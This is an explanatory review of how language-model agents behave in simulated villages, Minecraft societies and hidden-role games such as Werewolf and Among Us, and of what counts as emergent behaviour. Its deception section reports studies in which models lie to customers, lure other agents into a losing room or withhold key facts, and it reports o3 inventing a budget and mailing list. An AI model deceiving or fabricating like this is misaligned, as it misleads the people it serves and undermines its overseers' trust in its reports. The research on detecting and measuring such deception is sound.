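# Emergent social behaviour of language-model agents in simulated villages and social deduction games

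## Simulated towns, hidden-role games and what counts as emergent

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly reads a description of its situation and chooses what to do or say next. Since 2023, researchers have put groups of these agents into shared environments and recorded how they interact. One common environment is the simulated town, where agents have homes, jobs and neighbours and live through simulated days. Another is the social deduction game, such as Werewolf or Among Us, in which an informed minority hides its role and the majority tries to identify its members by talking and voting.

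Researchers have reported agents that throw parties, pass laws and betray their allies. It is often hard to tell from the headline result how much of this behaviour came from the agents and how much from the people who wrote their prompts.

### From language model to agent

On its own, a language model continues a text and keeps nothing between calls. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a language model plus a harness, which is the ordinary code that assembles the prompt, reads the model's answer, carries out actions and keeps track of state.

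On a typical turn, the harness starts from the system prompt, the standing text that describes who the agent is, what it can do and what it should aim at. In a town, this usually includes a persona with a name, job, character and goals. The harness adds an observation (where the agent is, who is nearby and what the others have just said) and a selection of items from memory. The model reads this and writes a reply containing an action or an utterance. The harness executes the reply, the world changes, and a record of the event goes into memory. The next turn begins with a new observation. Many town simulations keep these records in a memory stream, a dated log in plain language of what the agent has seen, said and done. Some add reflection, a step in which the agent draws general conclusions from recent memories and stores them as new ones.

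*Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) describes a version built on the video game Minecraft. Each cycle gives the agent its position, its health, the players and objects near it, new events and any messages. The agent returns a "private thoughts" field, an optional chat message and optional code that moves it into a room or casts a vote. The game keeps running while the model responds, so a slow model gets fewer turns.

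An agent can do only what its harness can translate into an action. If a model writes that its character slaps a neighbour, nothing happens in the simulation unless the researchers built an action for slapping. The agent's private thoughts are also an output that the harness requests, and they deserve some caution. A model may not write down everything that shapes its behaviour, especially in a field identifiable as one the researchers record. Casey and colleagues therefore leave private thoughts out of their measurements.

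### Towns without a winner, games with one

In an open-ended town, researchers supply the place, the personas and perhaps an event or two, then watch what the agents do. There is no winning condition, so the main result is a description of who talked to whom, what routines formed and whether news spread. A social deduction game has fixed roles, hidden information and a winner. The experimenter knows every role, and so can check players' claims about them and calculate a win rate over a few hundred games.

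Van Duijn and colleagues treat the difference between open-ended and role-based simulations as one of degree. Open-ended simulations "still involve design choices that seed the outcomes", and tightly scripted systems also produce unplanned behaviour. AgentVerse, for example, is a problem-solving system that recruits agents as experts and takes them through four fixed stages. Although nobody had designed them to, some agents volunteered help to their peers, and some gave up deviant behaviour when the others criticised it.

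Four games account for most of the hidden-role cases described later.

Werewolf, or Mafia, is the oldest of these games. Dmitry Davidoff, a psychology student in Moscow, devised it in 1986. At night the werewolves, who know one another, secretly pick a villager to kill. By day all survivors debate and vote one player out. Most versions add a seer, who learns one player's side each night, and a doctor, who can protect one player. The village wins by removing every werewolf, and the werewolves win once they equal the villagers in number. The werewolves have to lie every day about who they are, while ordinary villagers don't, though a seer may keep quiet to stay alive. Knowing one another gives the werewolves a large advantage. In simulations of perfect play without a seer, 50 werewolves among 10,000 players have nearly an even chance of winning.

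Avalon, a 2012 variant of the game The Resistance, eliminates no players. About a third of the five to ten players are evil and, with some optional exceptions, know who their allies are. One good player, Merlin, also knows who is evil. A leader proposes a team for each mission and everyone votes on it openly. If the players reject five teams in a row, the evil side wins. Each member of an approved team plays a card face down. Good players must play "success", evil players may play "fail", and one "fail" is usually enough to make the mission fail. The evil side wins if three missions fail. If three succeed, an evil player called the Assassin may guess who Merlin is, and a correct guess wins the game for the evil side. Evil players therefore have to lie about their loyalty, while Merlin has to steer the others without seeming to know too much.

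Among Us is a 2018 video game in which crewmates move around a spaceship doing small tasks. Impostors, who know each other, pretend to do tasks and kill crewmates when nobody is looking. A player who finds a body can call a meeting, where the living players talk and vote, and the player with the most votes leaves the game. The version in *Lies We Can See* (2026) has eight agents, two of them impostors, and lets each living agent speak up to three times per meeting. The crew wins by voting out both impostors or finishing every task. Each crewmate has three tasks, and dead crewmates keep working on theirs as ghosts. The impostors win when there are as many of them as living crewmates, or when the match runs past 200 steps. Crewmates can win without lying, but impostors have to lie about where they were and what they did there.

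Secret Hitler (2016) is a game for five to ten players set in the parliament of the Weimar Republic. Liberals are the majority, and each knows only their own role. The fascists know one another and know which of them is Hitler, but with seven or more players Hitler does not know the other fascists. Each round a president nominates a chancellor and everyone votes on the pair. If the vote passes, the president draws three policy cards, secretly discards one and passes two to the chancellor, who enacts one. Liberals win by enacting five liberal policies or having Hitler executed. Fascists win by enacting six fascist policies, or by getting Hitler elected chancellor after three fascist policies have passed. Fascists, including Hitler, must pose as liberals. The deck has eleven fascist cards and six liberal ones, so about one in four opening draws is all fascist. Liberals may therefore have to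 pass a fascist policy, and fascists who pass one by choice can blame the draw.

### What emergent means

Emergent behaviour is a pattern in a group that arises from the agents' interaction and that nobody wrote into any one agent's instructions. The idea is much older than language models. In Luc Steels's 1995 naming game, simple agents met in pairs, had to name things for each other, and developed a shared vocabulary without central coordination. They followed hand-coded rules and had no background knowledge, so the vocabulary could only have come from their exchanges.

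Language models are trained on descriptions of nearly every institution humans have set up. Van Duijn and colleagues point out that when a town of agents settles on a norm, the agents may have worked it out among themselves or retrieved it from their training data, and the outcome looks the same. Some results are harder to explain as retrieval. Researchers who ran the naming game with agents based on Llama 3 and Claude 3.5 found strong collective biases in populations whose members appeared unbiased individually, which is about as clear a case of emergence as this literature has. They also found that a small committed minority could overturn an established convention.

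Several papers use "emergent" more loosely, calling a lie emergent if nobody told the agent to lie, even when a single agent lied to a single customer. Such a lie may be surprising, but it is not a group pattern and is better described with a different term.

### Planted, instructed, offered, unrequested

Imagine a village of four agents. The researchers tell Ada to hold a party on Saturday, and she does. The party is *planted*, because it starts from a goal or fact that the researchers gave to one agent. Bruno, whose persona describes a quarrelsome man, starts an argument about the music. The argument is *instructed*, because the researchers requested that behaviour through the system prompt, persona or game role. Carla's list of possible actions includes "punch", with a note that a punch lowers the target's health, and she punches Bruno. The punch is *offered*, because the researchers supplied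 and described a ready-made action but didn't tell her to use it. Dev stands at the door and asks every guest to promise not to argue. His request is *unrequested* behaviour, because no goal, persona or ready-made action accounts for it.

The labels apply to acts, not agents, and a single evening may need several. If Bruno presses the punch button, the quarrel is instructed and the means are offered. If guests pass on the news and people Ada never spoke to arrive, the party is still planted, but the spread of the news is not. Dev's rule becomes emergent only if other agents take it up, for example by posting someone at the door of the next party. An unrequested act also need not be original, since Dev's model was presumably trained on many stories about hosts who ask their guests to behave.

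Applying the labels requires the full prompts. Van Duijn and colleagues warn that a single word in a personality description can fundamentally change how an agent acts, plans and reflects, so a summary such as "each agent received a short biography" is not enough.

### Ability to deceive and inclination to deceive

Deception is a statement or act meant to make another agent believe something false, and the intent is hard to establish. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, use a hierarchy from research on animals. A stick insect misleads by its shape and an opossum plays dead by instinct, but a poker player bluffs based on a belief about what the opponent will think. Only the bluff is deception in the full sense. Researchers can distinguish it from a reflex by changing what the target seems to believe and checking whether the behaviour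 changes too.

An agent that plays a werewolf and denies it may well be bluffing in this sense. The denial shows that the agent can deceive, but not whether it leans towards deceit, because the lie was part of the role. The same applies to Among Us, where impostors "must deceive to survive", as *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) puts it. An instruction to win such a game is indirectly an instruction to lie, so in the terms above the lie is instructed. The builders of one widely used test environment based on the game see this a little differently. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Among Us*, present deception that arises "as a consequence of the game objectives". A post about the environment, *among us a sandbox for agentic deception*, correctly notes that the prompts explain the rules and the goal without ever demanding a lie, and calls the deception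 natural for that reason.

Smith and colleagues also compare a model in a deceptive role to an actor, who says false things to an audience that knows they are fiction. The comparison fits the other players less well than the researcher who wrote the prompt, because the model's lies can actually deceive them. Either way, winning as a werewolf is evidence that a model can invent a false account and defend it under questioning. A different experiment is needed to find out what the model does when it could choose to be honest.

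*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested 18 models as customer-service agents, with and without an instruction to lie. Each model first had to show, in a neutral test, that it knew what the customer was owed. The models lied in about 24–25% of cases on average when given only a business reason to deny the claim, and in about 69% when told to deny it and invent an explanation. The second prompt also contained a deceptive role and worked examples, so the gap can't be attributed to the instruction alone. With the most distrustful customers, Gemini 2.5 Flash lied in 9% of cases without the instruction and 88% with it, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied in 53% even without it. GPT-5.5 did not lie in either condition. Presumably it could have, so even the instructed condition measures obedience as well as ability, and a model that plays a werewolf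 badly may be unwilling to deceive rather than unable.

Casey and colleagues used a group game with no deceptive role. Four agents choose among four rooms, three of which hold food. An agent alone in a food room gets 2 points, two agents get 1 point each, and three or more get nothing. Any agent in the fourth room, the "death room", loses a point. One agent knows which room is the death room and can reach the top score whether or not it shares this. The informed agent behaved deceptively in 73% of runs overall. The rate ranged from 6% for GPT-5.6 Terra to all 49 runs for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6.

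The figure depends on a broad definition of deception that includes silence. Grok 4.6 mostly withheld what it knew, whereas Claude Opus 5 proposed the death room to another agent in 90% of its runs, which is deception on almost any definition. Only one of 392 runs was classed as a false statement about a room's safety or the agent's own knowledge, but each run received only one category, so a run classed as a lure may also have included a false statement. Deception fell sharply in six of the eight models when the researchers told all four agents that one of them knew which room was the death room.

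*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) provides weaker evidence. Agents in a resource game announced their next move before making a move. Without permission to lie, their moves differed from their announcements 44% of the time, compared with 65% when they had permission. Some of these mismatches may have been changes of mind rather than lies, so the 44% figure is probably too high as an estimate of deceit.

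Instructed and spontaneous lying may also differ inside the model. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Luikham (2026) compared the directions in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's internal activity associated with each. Their cosine similarity was about 0.5, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. Classifiers trained on spontaneous deception also transferred better to instructed deception than the reverse. The study covers only one model, which is now old. If the pattern holds more widely, a lie detector trained on the instructed lies in Werewolf transcripts would miss many spontaneous ones.

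## Smallville: daily routines and a Valentine's Day party

Research on simulated towns largely starts with Smallville, a cartoon village of 25 language-model agents that a team from Stanford and Google built in 2023. In *Generative Agents*, Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) wanted characters that would stay believable over days, not just for one reply. The year before, several members of the team had used a language model to fill a mock online forum with invented users, but those users remembered nothing. Smallville's residents kept a record of what happened to them and used it to plan. Over two simulated days, they went to work, gossiped about an election and held a Valentine's Day party.

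The agents ran on gpt3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, because GPT-4 was still available by invitation only. That model is very weak by current standards, but Van Duijn and colleagues still use the agent design to teach social simulation in 2026. Their students run the same scenario twice, once with the standard memory and once with a memory biased towards the negative.

### The town and its residents

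Smallville looks like the video game The Sims. It has houses, a college dorm, a café, a bar, a park and a few shops. The researchers wrote one paragraph about each agent's job and relationships, and the harness entered each phrase as one of the agent's first memories. John Lin's paragraph describes him as a pharmacist who loves his family, thinks his neighbour Sam Moore is a kind man and likes to discuss local politics with his colleague Tom Moreno. When John and Tom later talk about Sam's chances of becoming mayor, they are acting on an interest the researchers gave them.

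The software stores the town as a tree of buildings, the rooms inside them and the objects inside those rooms. Each agent knows only the parts it started with or has seen since. If Eddy Lin, John's son, decides to take a short walk, the harness lists the areas Eddy knows and prompts the model to choose one. It repeats this for the places inside that area until the model has chosen a particular spot in the family garden. Ordinary game code then moves Eddy there. When an agent uses an object, the model also determines how the object changes, so the café's coffee machine goes from "off" to "brewing coffee".

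A user can intervene in plain language by changing the state of an object or speaking to an agent as its "inner voice". When a user sets Isabella's stove to "burning", she turns it off and makes breakfast again. Agents tend to treat the inner voice as a command. When a user told John this way to run against Sam, he entered the race and told his wife and son.

### How an agent chooses what to remember

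The memory stream is a list of entries, each with a plain-language description, the time it was created and the time the agent last retrieved it. Most entries are observations, such as "Isabella Rodriguez is setting out the pastries" or "The refrigerator is empty". The list soon grows longer than the model's context window, the amount of text the model can read at once. Summarising the whole list worked badly. When Isabella answered a question about her passions from a summary of all her experiences, she talked vaguely about collaborations and cleanliness. When she answered from a few well-chosen memories, she talked about making people feel welcome and planning events such as the party.

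The harness therefore scores every memory against the current situation, using three quantities:

- Recency is 0.995 to the power of *h*, where *h* is the number of game hours since the agent last retrieved the memory. Using a memory makes it fresh again.
- Importance is a whole number from 1 to 10, which the model assigns when the memory enters the stream. It gave 2 to cleaning a room and 8 to asking a crush out on a date.
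- Relevance measures how close the memory is in meaning to the current situation. The harness turns both into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and computes their cosine similarity.

It then rescales each quantity so that the lowest value among the memories becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, and adds them up:

score = (*a* × recency) + (*b* × importance) + (*c* × relevance)

Park and colleagues set all three weights, *a*, *b* and *c*, to 1. The best-scoring memories go into the prompt until the context window is full.

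Suppose Isabella is about to talk to her friend Maria about plans for 14 February, and has only three memories. The hours, importance ratings and similarities below are invented.

| Memory | Hours since last retrieved | Recency (rescaled) | Importance (rescaled) | Relevance (rescaled) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isabella is planning a party | 10 | 0.951 (0.59) | 8 (1.00) | 0.80 (1.00) | 2.59 |
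| The refrigerator is empty | 1 | 0.995 (1.00) | 2 (0.00) | 0.20 (0.00) | 1.00 |
| Maria is studying for a chemistry test | 24 | 0.887 (0.00) | 3 (0.17) | 0.50 (0.50) | 0.67 |

The party plan scores highest by a wide margin. The empty refrigerator scores higher than the memory about Maria, although Isabella is about to talk to Maria. Before rescaling, recency hardly matters over two days, because a memory's recency score falls by only about 11% in 24 hours and takes almost six days to halve. Rescaling stretches that small gap to the full range from 0 to 1, so a trivial memory of something that has just happened can displace an older, more useful one. A real agent has far more memories and room for many of them in the prompt, but this is one way it could fail to recall something in its memory stream.

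### Reflection, plans and conversations

Agents that rely on observations alone are poor at judging what matters. The researchers asked Klaus Mueller, a sociology student, to choose one person to spend an hour with. Using only observations, he chose Wolfgang, a dorm neighbour he met often but only in passing. With reflection, he chose Maria Lopez, who shared his interest in research.

An agent reflects when the importance scores of its latest observations add up to more than 150, which happened two or three times a day. The harness gives the model the agent's 100 most recent memories and prompts it for the three most salient questions that could be answered from them. It retrieves memories for each question, then prompts the model for five insights and the numbers of the memories that support them. The harness stores the insights in the memory stream with pointers to their evidence. Later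 reflections can build on earlier ones, so an agent can get from "Klaus is reading about gentrification" to "Klaus is highly dedicated to his research" in a few steps.

Planning keeps agents from needlessly repeating activities. Without a plan, when the model chose what Klaus should do at each moment, he ate lunch at noon, 12:30 and one. In the full design, each agent first drafts its day in five to eight broad pieces, such as classes at ten and composing from one to five. The model then breaks these into hours, and the hours into steps of 5 to 15 minutes, such as fetching a snack at four. To save work, it fills in the fine detail only for the near future. The plan also goes into the memory stream.

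The prompt for a new day contains the agent's traits, a summary of its recent experience and an outline of the day before, and ends with "1)" for the model to continue. So an agent that got up at seven yesterday has an example to follow today. The continuity of these daily routines is impressive, but the routines are instructed behaviour, because the harness prompts every agent for a daily schedule and gives it an occupation to plan around.

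At every step of the simulation, the agent also records what is happening nearby, and the harness prompts the model to decide whether the agent should react or carry on with its plan. Agents rarely react to seeing an easel. When John comes home early and sees Eddy walking in the garden, the harness retrieves John's memories about Eddy, including that Eddy is composing a piece for class, and the model suggests that John ask about the music. The harness then rewrites the rest of John's plan and generates the conversation one line at a time, using a summary of the speaker's memories of the other, until one of them ends it. Conversation in Smallville is closer to offered behaviour than to something the agents came up with, because although nobody tells John to talk to Eddy, the harness repeatedly prompts for a reaction and has a built-in procedure for conversations.

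### The party

Isabella Rodriguez runs Hobbs Cafe. Before the simulation began, Park and colleagues gave her the intention to hold a Valentine's Day party there from 5 to 7 pm on 14 February. They also wrote in Maria's description that she had a crush on Klaus. They report that they specified nothing else about the party.

Isabella invited friends and customers when she ran into them, and spent the afternoon of the 13th decorating the café. Maria, a regular customer and close friend, came in and agreed to help when Isabella asked. That night Maria invited Klaus to the party, and he accepted. In all, twelve agents besides Isabella heard about the party. Five of them, including Maria and Klaus, came to the café at five o'clock the next day.

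The researchers then interviewed the seven who had stayed away. Three had other commitments, including Rajiv Patel, a painter who was too busy with an upcoming show. The other four said they were interested but had not planned to come on the day.

The researchers planted the party and the crush, but it is less clear whether they also planted the invitations. *Affordable Generative Agents* (2024), which presents a cheaper design and uses Smallville as its baseline, describes Isabella as planning to "invite as many people as possible". If her starting instructions included a similar goal, the invitations were planted too. Even if they didn't, a language model can readily associate a party with guests and decorations without explicit instructions.

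Maria's invitation to Klaus was more plausibly unrequested. Nobody told her to ask him out, and she could invite him to the party only because she had heard about it. But the researchers had given Maria a secret crush on Klaus and another agent a Valentine's Day party to plan, and a model trained on many love stories could easily predict the invitation from that setup. Klaus's acceptance is even weaker evidence, because the agents rarely refused anything.

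The attendance is the most interesting part because no single agent's instructions included all the steps it required. Isabella or someone else had to mention the party to a guest, who then had to remember it, plan to go, and keep to that plan through a day of interruptions. A small gathering at the right place and time therefore counts as emergent in the strict sense, even though the idea for the party was planted.

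### How far the news travelled

The researchers also planted the news in Smallville that Sam Moore was running for mayor, which only Sam knew at the start. He told Tom at the grocery shop, and Tom later discussed Sam's chances with John, who had heard the news from someone else. After two days the researchers asked every agent whether they knew about the party and who was running for mayor. Eight of the 25 agents (32%) knew about Sam's candidacy and thirteen (52%) knew about the party, counting the agent who started each piece of news. For every "yes", the researchers found the conversation in which the agent had learned the news, so none of these answers was invented.

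The check covered only "yes" answers, so an agent that had heard the news but failed to retrieve it would have counted as a "no". Such a failure occurred elsewhere in the study, when Rajiv told an interviewer that he had not followed the election closely, although he had heard that Sam was running. The counts may therefore slightly understate how many agents had heard the news.

The researchers also measured how many agents knew one another. They asked each agent about every other agent at the start and again at the end, and drew a link between two agents if each knew of the other. The density of the resulting network is the number of links divided by the number of possible pairs:

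density = 2*E* / (*V* × (*V* − 1))

Here *E* is the number of links and *V* is the number of agents. With 25 agents, there are 300 possible pairs. Density rose from 0.167 to 0.74, or from about 50 linked pairs to 222. Of 453 answers about other agents, six (1.3%) were hallucinated.

In some of these acquaintances, agents remembered what they had discussed. Sam first met Latoya Williams in the park, where she told him about her photography project, and at a later meeting he asked how it was going. But the measure requires only that two agents have heard of each other, and it can hardly fall, because agents usually remember those they have met.

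Counting only the pairs still in contact may give quite a different picture. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) let 50 agents message one another freely and recorded who stayed in touch. Almost everyone made contact in the first hours, but most pairs then stopped talking and only a few continued regularly. Smallville's rising density is compatible with the same pattern, since it would also count pairs that spoke once and never again.

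It is also unclear how much the headline numbers depend on the elaborate agents. Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, reproduced group-level results from eight published simulations, including Smallville, after replacing each agent with a simple model fitted to a language model's answers. This substitution works best when all agents react to the same information, and less well when they respond only to those around them, as when they pass on news in Smallville. Where it works, the totals alone are weak evidence about memory, reflection or planning. The language model's contribution is easier to see in the reasons and conversations behind the totals, such as Maria's invitation or Rajiv's excuse.

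### Running the party again

All the group results come from one run of two simulated days, so it is unclear how much was luck. The run took several days of real time and cost thousands of dollars in model fees, which explains why it wasn't repeated. Alisch and colleagues criticise most of the field for relying on single runs. They ran their own world ten times from the same starting point, and 32 of 37 measured properties were stable across runs. That is encouraging for simulations of this kind, but it doesn't show which of Smallville's results would have held up.

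*Infected Smallville* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reran the town with GPT-4.1-mini. In three ordinary runs, 8, 6 and 8 guests came to the party, compared with 5 in the original, and 12 or 13 agents knew about it shortly before it began. Five agents attended every time: Maria, Klaus, Sam, Ayesha Khan and Giorgio Rossi. Ayesha, Klaus and Sam did not know Isabella at the start of the simulation, so in each run the news had to reach them through a new acquaintance or an intermediary. The party is evidently robust, and the guest list seems to depend partly on the personas and starting relationships.

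Choi and colleagues changed parts of the original design in their replication. They forced the model to answer in a fixed format, because invalid answers had often sent agents to a default activity such as visiting the park. They added step-by-step reasoning to almost every decision. They also replaced the yes-or-no question about starting a conversation with a score that the harness converts into a probability, after finding that small changes in the question's wording could change the answer. This sensitivity to wording also matters for the 2023 results, because news in Smallville spreads only when agents decide to talk.

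Choi and colleagues, who were mainly interested in disease, did three further runs in which every agent read a news article about swine flu on the evening before the party. Attendance fell to 1, 2 and 1, and in two of the runs Isabella postponed the event. The average number of agents that knew about the party fell only from 12.67 to 10.67, so most of the drop in attendance came from agents that knew and stayed away.

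The prompt strongly encouraged caution, so Isabella's decision to postpone the party was at least partly instructed, even though it looks spontaneous. It included an instruction to explain how the news might affect each character's "social interactions" and daily activities, and a statement that a few neighbours had seemed unwell lately. The ordinary runs had neither the news nor this instruction. In one further run, the news was an article about diabetes and seven guests came, so the agents were responding, sensibly, to the risk of infection and not to bad news in general.

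Later, Project Sid put many more agents into one world, and Emergence World ran the same town on different models.

### Were the agents believable?

Park and colleagues tested individual agents more carefully than the group. They wrote 25 interview questions, five each on self-knowledge, memory, plans, reactions and reflections. The questions ranged from "Who is running for mayor?" to what the agent would do if its breakfast were burning. The agents answered them at the end of the two days.

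Each agent answered in four versions: one with the full design, one without access to reflections, one without access to reflections or plans, and one without access to the memory stream. For a human comparison, a different crowdworker for each agent watched a replay of its life, read its memories and answered in its voice. Then 100 evaluators each watched a replay of one agent and, for one question from each area, ranked the five answers from most to least believable.

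The researchers turned the rankings into scores with TrueSkill, an extension of the Elo rating. An Elo rating is computed from wins and losses and predicts how often one player will beat another.

| Version | TrueSkill score |
|---|---|
| Full design | 29.89 |
| No reflection | 26.88 |
| No reflection or planning | 25.64 |
| Human crowdworkers | 22.95 |
| No memory, reflection or planning | 21.21 |

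All the differences were statistically significant except the one between the crowdworkers and the version with no memory. The answers became less believable with each part the researchers removed, which supports the design.

Park and colleagues also report that the full design beats the version without memory by eight standard deviations. In TrueSkill, the standard deviation measures uncertainty about a rating, which shrinks as more comparisons come in, and not how much the answers varied in quality. The figure therefore shows that the ranking is reliable, but not that the gap is huge.

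The agents also did not outperform people in any strong sense. The crowdworkers were strangers playing a part, and four of them wrote answers so poor that the researchers had other workers redo them. Park and colleagues say this was a check for basic competence, not a measure of the best humans can do.

The bigger limitation for studying emergent behaviour is that all four versions shared the same past. The researchers ran the town once with the full design and removed parts only for the interviews. This kept the comparison fair, because separate simulations would have produced different lives, but nobody tested whether the party would have happened without reflection or whether the news would have travelled as far without planning.

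### What went wrong

The agents seldom invented whole events, but they forgot things and added details. Tom was not sure that there would be a Valentine's Day party, but remembered that he had to discuss the election with Isabella at the party, "if one is happening". He had retrieved the memory of agreeing to talk there but not the memory of hearing about the party. Isabella correctly said that Sam was running for mayor, but added that he would make an announcement the next day, which she and Sam had never discussed. Yuriko Yamamoto said that her neighbour Adam Smith had written *Wealth of Nations*, a detail the language model drew from its training data about the economist of the same name.

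Other mistakes came from agents missing unwritten rules. The dorm bathroom was for one person, but some agents walked in while it was occupied, presumably because dorm bathrooms usually have room for several. A few entered shops after closing time. As agents learned about more places, they also made odder choices, such as going to the bar for lunch. The researchers expected that clearer descriptions, such as "one-person bathroom", would fix some of these mistakes. They are probably right, but more of the agents' good manners would then come from instructions.

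Excessive politeness is a bigger problem for studying social behaviour. Mei Lin greeted her husband formally, asked about his day and told him it had been good talking to him "as always". Other agents suggested that Isabella add a Shakespeare reading or a professional networking session to her party, and she rarely refused, although neither idea suited her character. She eventually described herself as very interested in literature. Park and colleagues suspect the cause is instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests and be helpful.

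This makes agreement in Smallville hard to interpret. Maria's help with the decorations may reflect her friendship with Isabella, or just the model's tendency to agree. Attendance is better evidence, because an agent could say yes and still not go to the café. Four agents expressed interest in the party but never came. A town of such agents probably also has less conflict than a real one. Smallville's residents gossiped and sometimes disagreed about Sam, but Park and colleagues describe no serious quarrels.

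### A gathering with real guests

In June 2025, agents in the AI Village organised an event for people, with a great deal of human help. The AI Village is a project run by AI Digest in which agents with their own computers and internet access work towards a shared goal for about two hours a day. AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* reports that 23 people, against a goal of 100, came to Dolores Park in San Francisco on 18 June to hear an interactive story that the agents had written. The agents also made the slides and the sign-up form, publicised the event and recruited a host. But OpenAI's o3 invented a budget and a mailing list of 93 people, and all four agents spent four days looking for the list, even after several people told them it did not exist. Staff eventually told the agents to give up on a venue and pick a park, and supplied someone to livestream the event. AI Digest's *Write a story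 and celebrate it with 100 people in person* records that viewers taught the agents to paste a working link to the sign-up form. In *PRIMARY HOPE*, the volunteer host, Schiavo, describes bringing a laptop and satellite internet, reading the story aloud and counting the audience's votes on the plot. She already knew most of the guests. When the first vote led to a part of the story that made no sense, she asked the agents to fix the slides, and they did. Schiavo helped the agents with a second event, in June 2026, from the first day, and she signed the venue's rental agreement and did the shopping. AI Digest's *Village Echoes* reports that 15 people attended, from more than 70 sign-ups.

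## Larger societies: jobs, taxes, religion and markets

Smallville had 25 residents, and its researchers ran the town once. In 2024 the start-up Altera put much larger groups of agents into Minecraft, a video game in which players roam freely, gather materials and craft tools. Altera's co-founder Robert Yang, a former MIT neuroscientist, wanted to build what he calls digital humans and see how they would behave as a society. In *Project Sid*, Ahn, Becker and colleagues (2024) report that the agents took up different jobs, voted on taxes and spread a religion.

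Altera ran Minecraft simulations with over 1,000 agents, but its game server could not handle the load and some agents became unresponsive. The published results come from groups of up to 500. Altera's prompts guided these agents more than Tom's Guide suggested in *A company gave 1,000 AI agents access to Minecraft*, which described a world of agents "left to their own devices".

### Agents built from parallel modules

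A Smallville agent does one thing at a time, while an agent in Project Sid runs ten modules in parallel. The modules handle functions such as memory, goals, speech and physical skills, and they all read and update a shared record of the agent's state. Many of them are separately prompted calls to a language model, mainly GPT-4o. Running the modules in parallel lets an agent react to danger while it is still planning, but they can contradict each other. For example, if Bob asks Abby for a pickaxe, her speech module may answer "Sure thing!" while her action module sends her off exploring, and Bob then tries to mine with a tool he doesn't have.

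Altera's solution is a module called the cognitive controller, which receives a filtered summary of the agent's state, makes the main decision and passes it to both speech and action. Ahn and colleagues note that designers can also use the filter to make agents highly sociable, by always letting social information through. Yang told Mitchell (2025), in *‘Digital humans’ in a virtual world*, that Altera also prompts the agents to be pro-social, so their general friendliness comes from instructions.

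A social awareness module tracks what other agents are doing and how they seem to feel. In one test, a chef had to share limited food among four hungry characters who liked him to different degrees. Over six runs, he gave the most to those he thought valued him most. He had been told to hand out food, but apparently not to favour anyone.

In a larger test, 50 agents with different personalities lived together for four hours and formed opinions of one another. For agents judged by at least five others, these opinions had a correlation of 0.81 with how likeable the agents' personality descriptions were. Without the social modules, the correlation was 0.62 and opinions stayed closer to neutral. The agents could evidently recognise each other's personalities, though these had been assigned in their instructions.

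### How the villagers got their jobs

For the experiment on jobs, Altera put 30 agents in a village for 20 minutes and ran each condition three times. All agents had the same personality and the same goal, to survive and create an efficient community. They also had the locations of farmland, a pasture, a forest, a cave full of ores and the town hall. Each agent generated a subgoal every 5 to 10 seconds, and Altera afterwards used GPT-4o to label the agent's role from sets of five subgoals.

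The roles included farmer, miner, engineer, guard, explorer and blacksmith. A Chinese press report, Huxiu's *AI替主人社交一个月，当了147次红娘* (2026), puts the total at 15. Most agents kept their role and acted accordingly. Farmers gathered seeds, artists picked flowers and guards crafted fences. The exact number of jobs means little because it depends on how GPT-4o labelled the subgoals. For example, Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that one "engineer" who wanted to work on advanced farming techniques could equally be called a farmer.

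The prompt accounts for a good part of this result. It instructs each agent to keep its current subgoal until it has accomplished it, which at least partly explains why the jobs are stable. The list of places comes close to offering the agents a choice between farming, herding, woodcutting and mining. Every agent is also described as preferring to work alone and letting others know what it is doing, which is almost ideal for dividing up work.

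When Altera removed the social awareness module, the agents' jobs became less stable and more alike. Ahn and colleagues conclude that agents need to model one another to specialise. The comparison supports this, but the reason may simply be that the full prompt includes a summary of what the other agents are doing. Without it, 30 agents with the same personality, goal and map have little reason to choose different work. Still, nobody told any agent to pick a job that others had neglected. The spread of agents across jobs depended on information about the group, and it is the part of this experiment that best fits the strict definition of emergent.

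Altera also changed the village's shared goal. Scouts and strategists appeared only when the goal was a military society with strong defences, and curators and collectors only when it was an artistic village. These roles were instructed, since the goals all but specified them.

### A vote on taxes

The tax experiment had 25 ordinary agents, three influencers and a remote election manager. A constitution required everyone to deposit 20% of their possessions in a community chest. Each 20-minute run had five tax periods before a constitutional change and five after. Altera did four runs with influencers who argued for higher taxes and four with influencers who argued for lower ones.

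Before the constitution changed, agents paid roughly 20% in tax on average. The harness then collected opinions on the constitution, the election manager turned them into amendments, and the ordinary agents voted. In one run with anti-tax influencers, the tax rate fell to 5–10% and average payments fell to 9%. With pro-tax influencers, payments rose. In a control condition, Altera collected the opinions but left the constitution unchanged, and payments stayed level. Influencers also campaigned in these runs, so the agents were responding to the text of the law rather than directly to the campaign.

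The agents were instructed at nearly every step. The prompts contained the constitution, the harness signalled each tax period, and each citizen had to give an opinion and a vote. The campaign was also set up in advance. One influencer's persona includes the view that the tax "should be around 5-10%", exactly the range in the amended constitution. Influencers also sent their opinions to the election manager, so this range could have reached the ballot even if the influencers persuaded nobody.

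The votes are better evidence of influence, because only the 25 ordinary agents cast them. Ahn and colleagues report that opinions and votes shifted towards the influencers' side. But language-model agents tend to agree with what others propose, as they did in Smallville, so these citizens may have approved whatever was on the ballot. Runs without influencers would have helped settle this, but Altera reports none.

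Oddly, when several modules were removed at once, payments rose after the change under both kinds of influencer. The removed modules evidently matter, but the test doesn't show which ones. The most spontaneous behaviour may have been that of an agent with the job of guard, which in several runs chose to watch over the community chests although Altera had set up no enforcement of the tax.

### Twenty priests and a pasta party

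The religion experiment was a single run of two and a half hours with 500 agents, about 200 of them in six towns and the rest in the countryside. Altera introduced the religion by making 20 agents in the town of Meadowbrook priests of Pastafarianism, a parody religion devoted to the Flying Spaghetti Monster. It also instructed them to preach, by giving them a persona in which they "cannot help but continue to invite others" to join.

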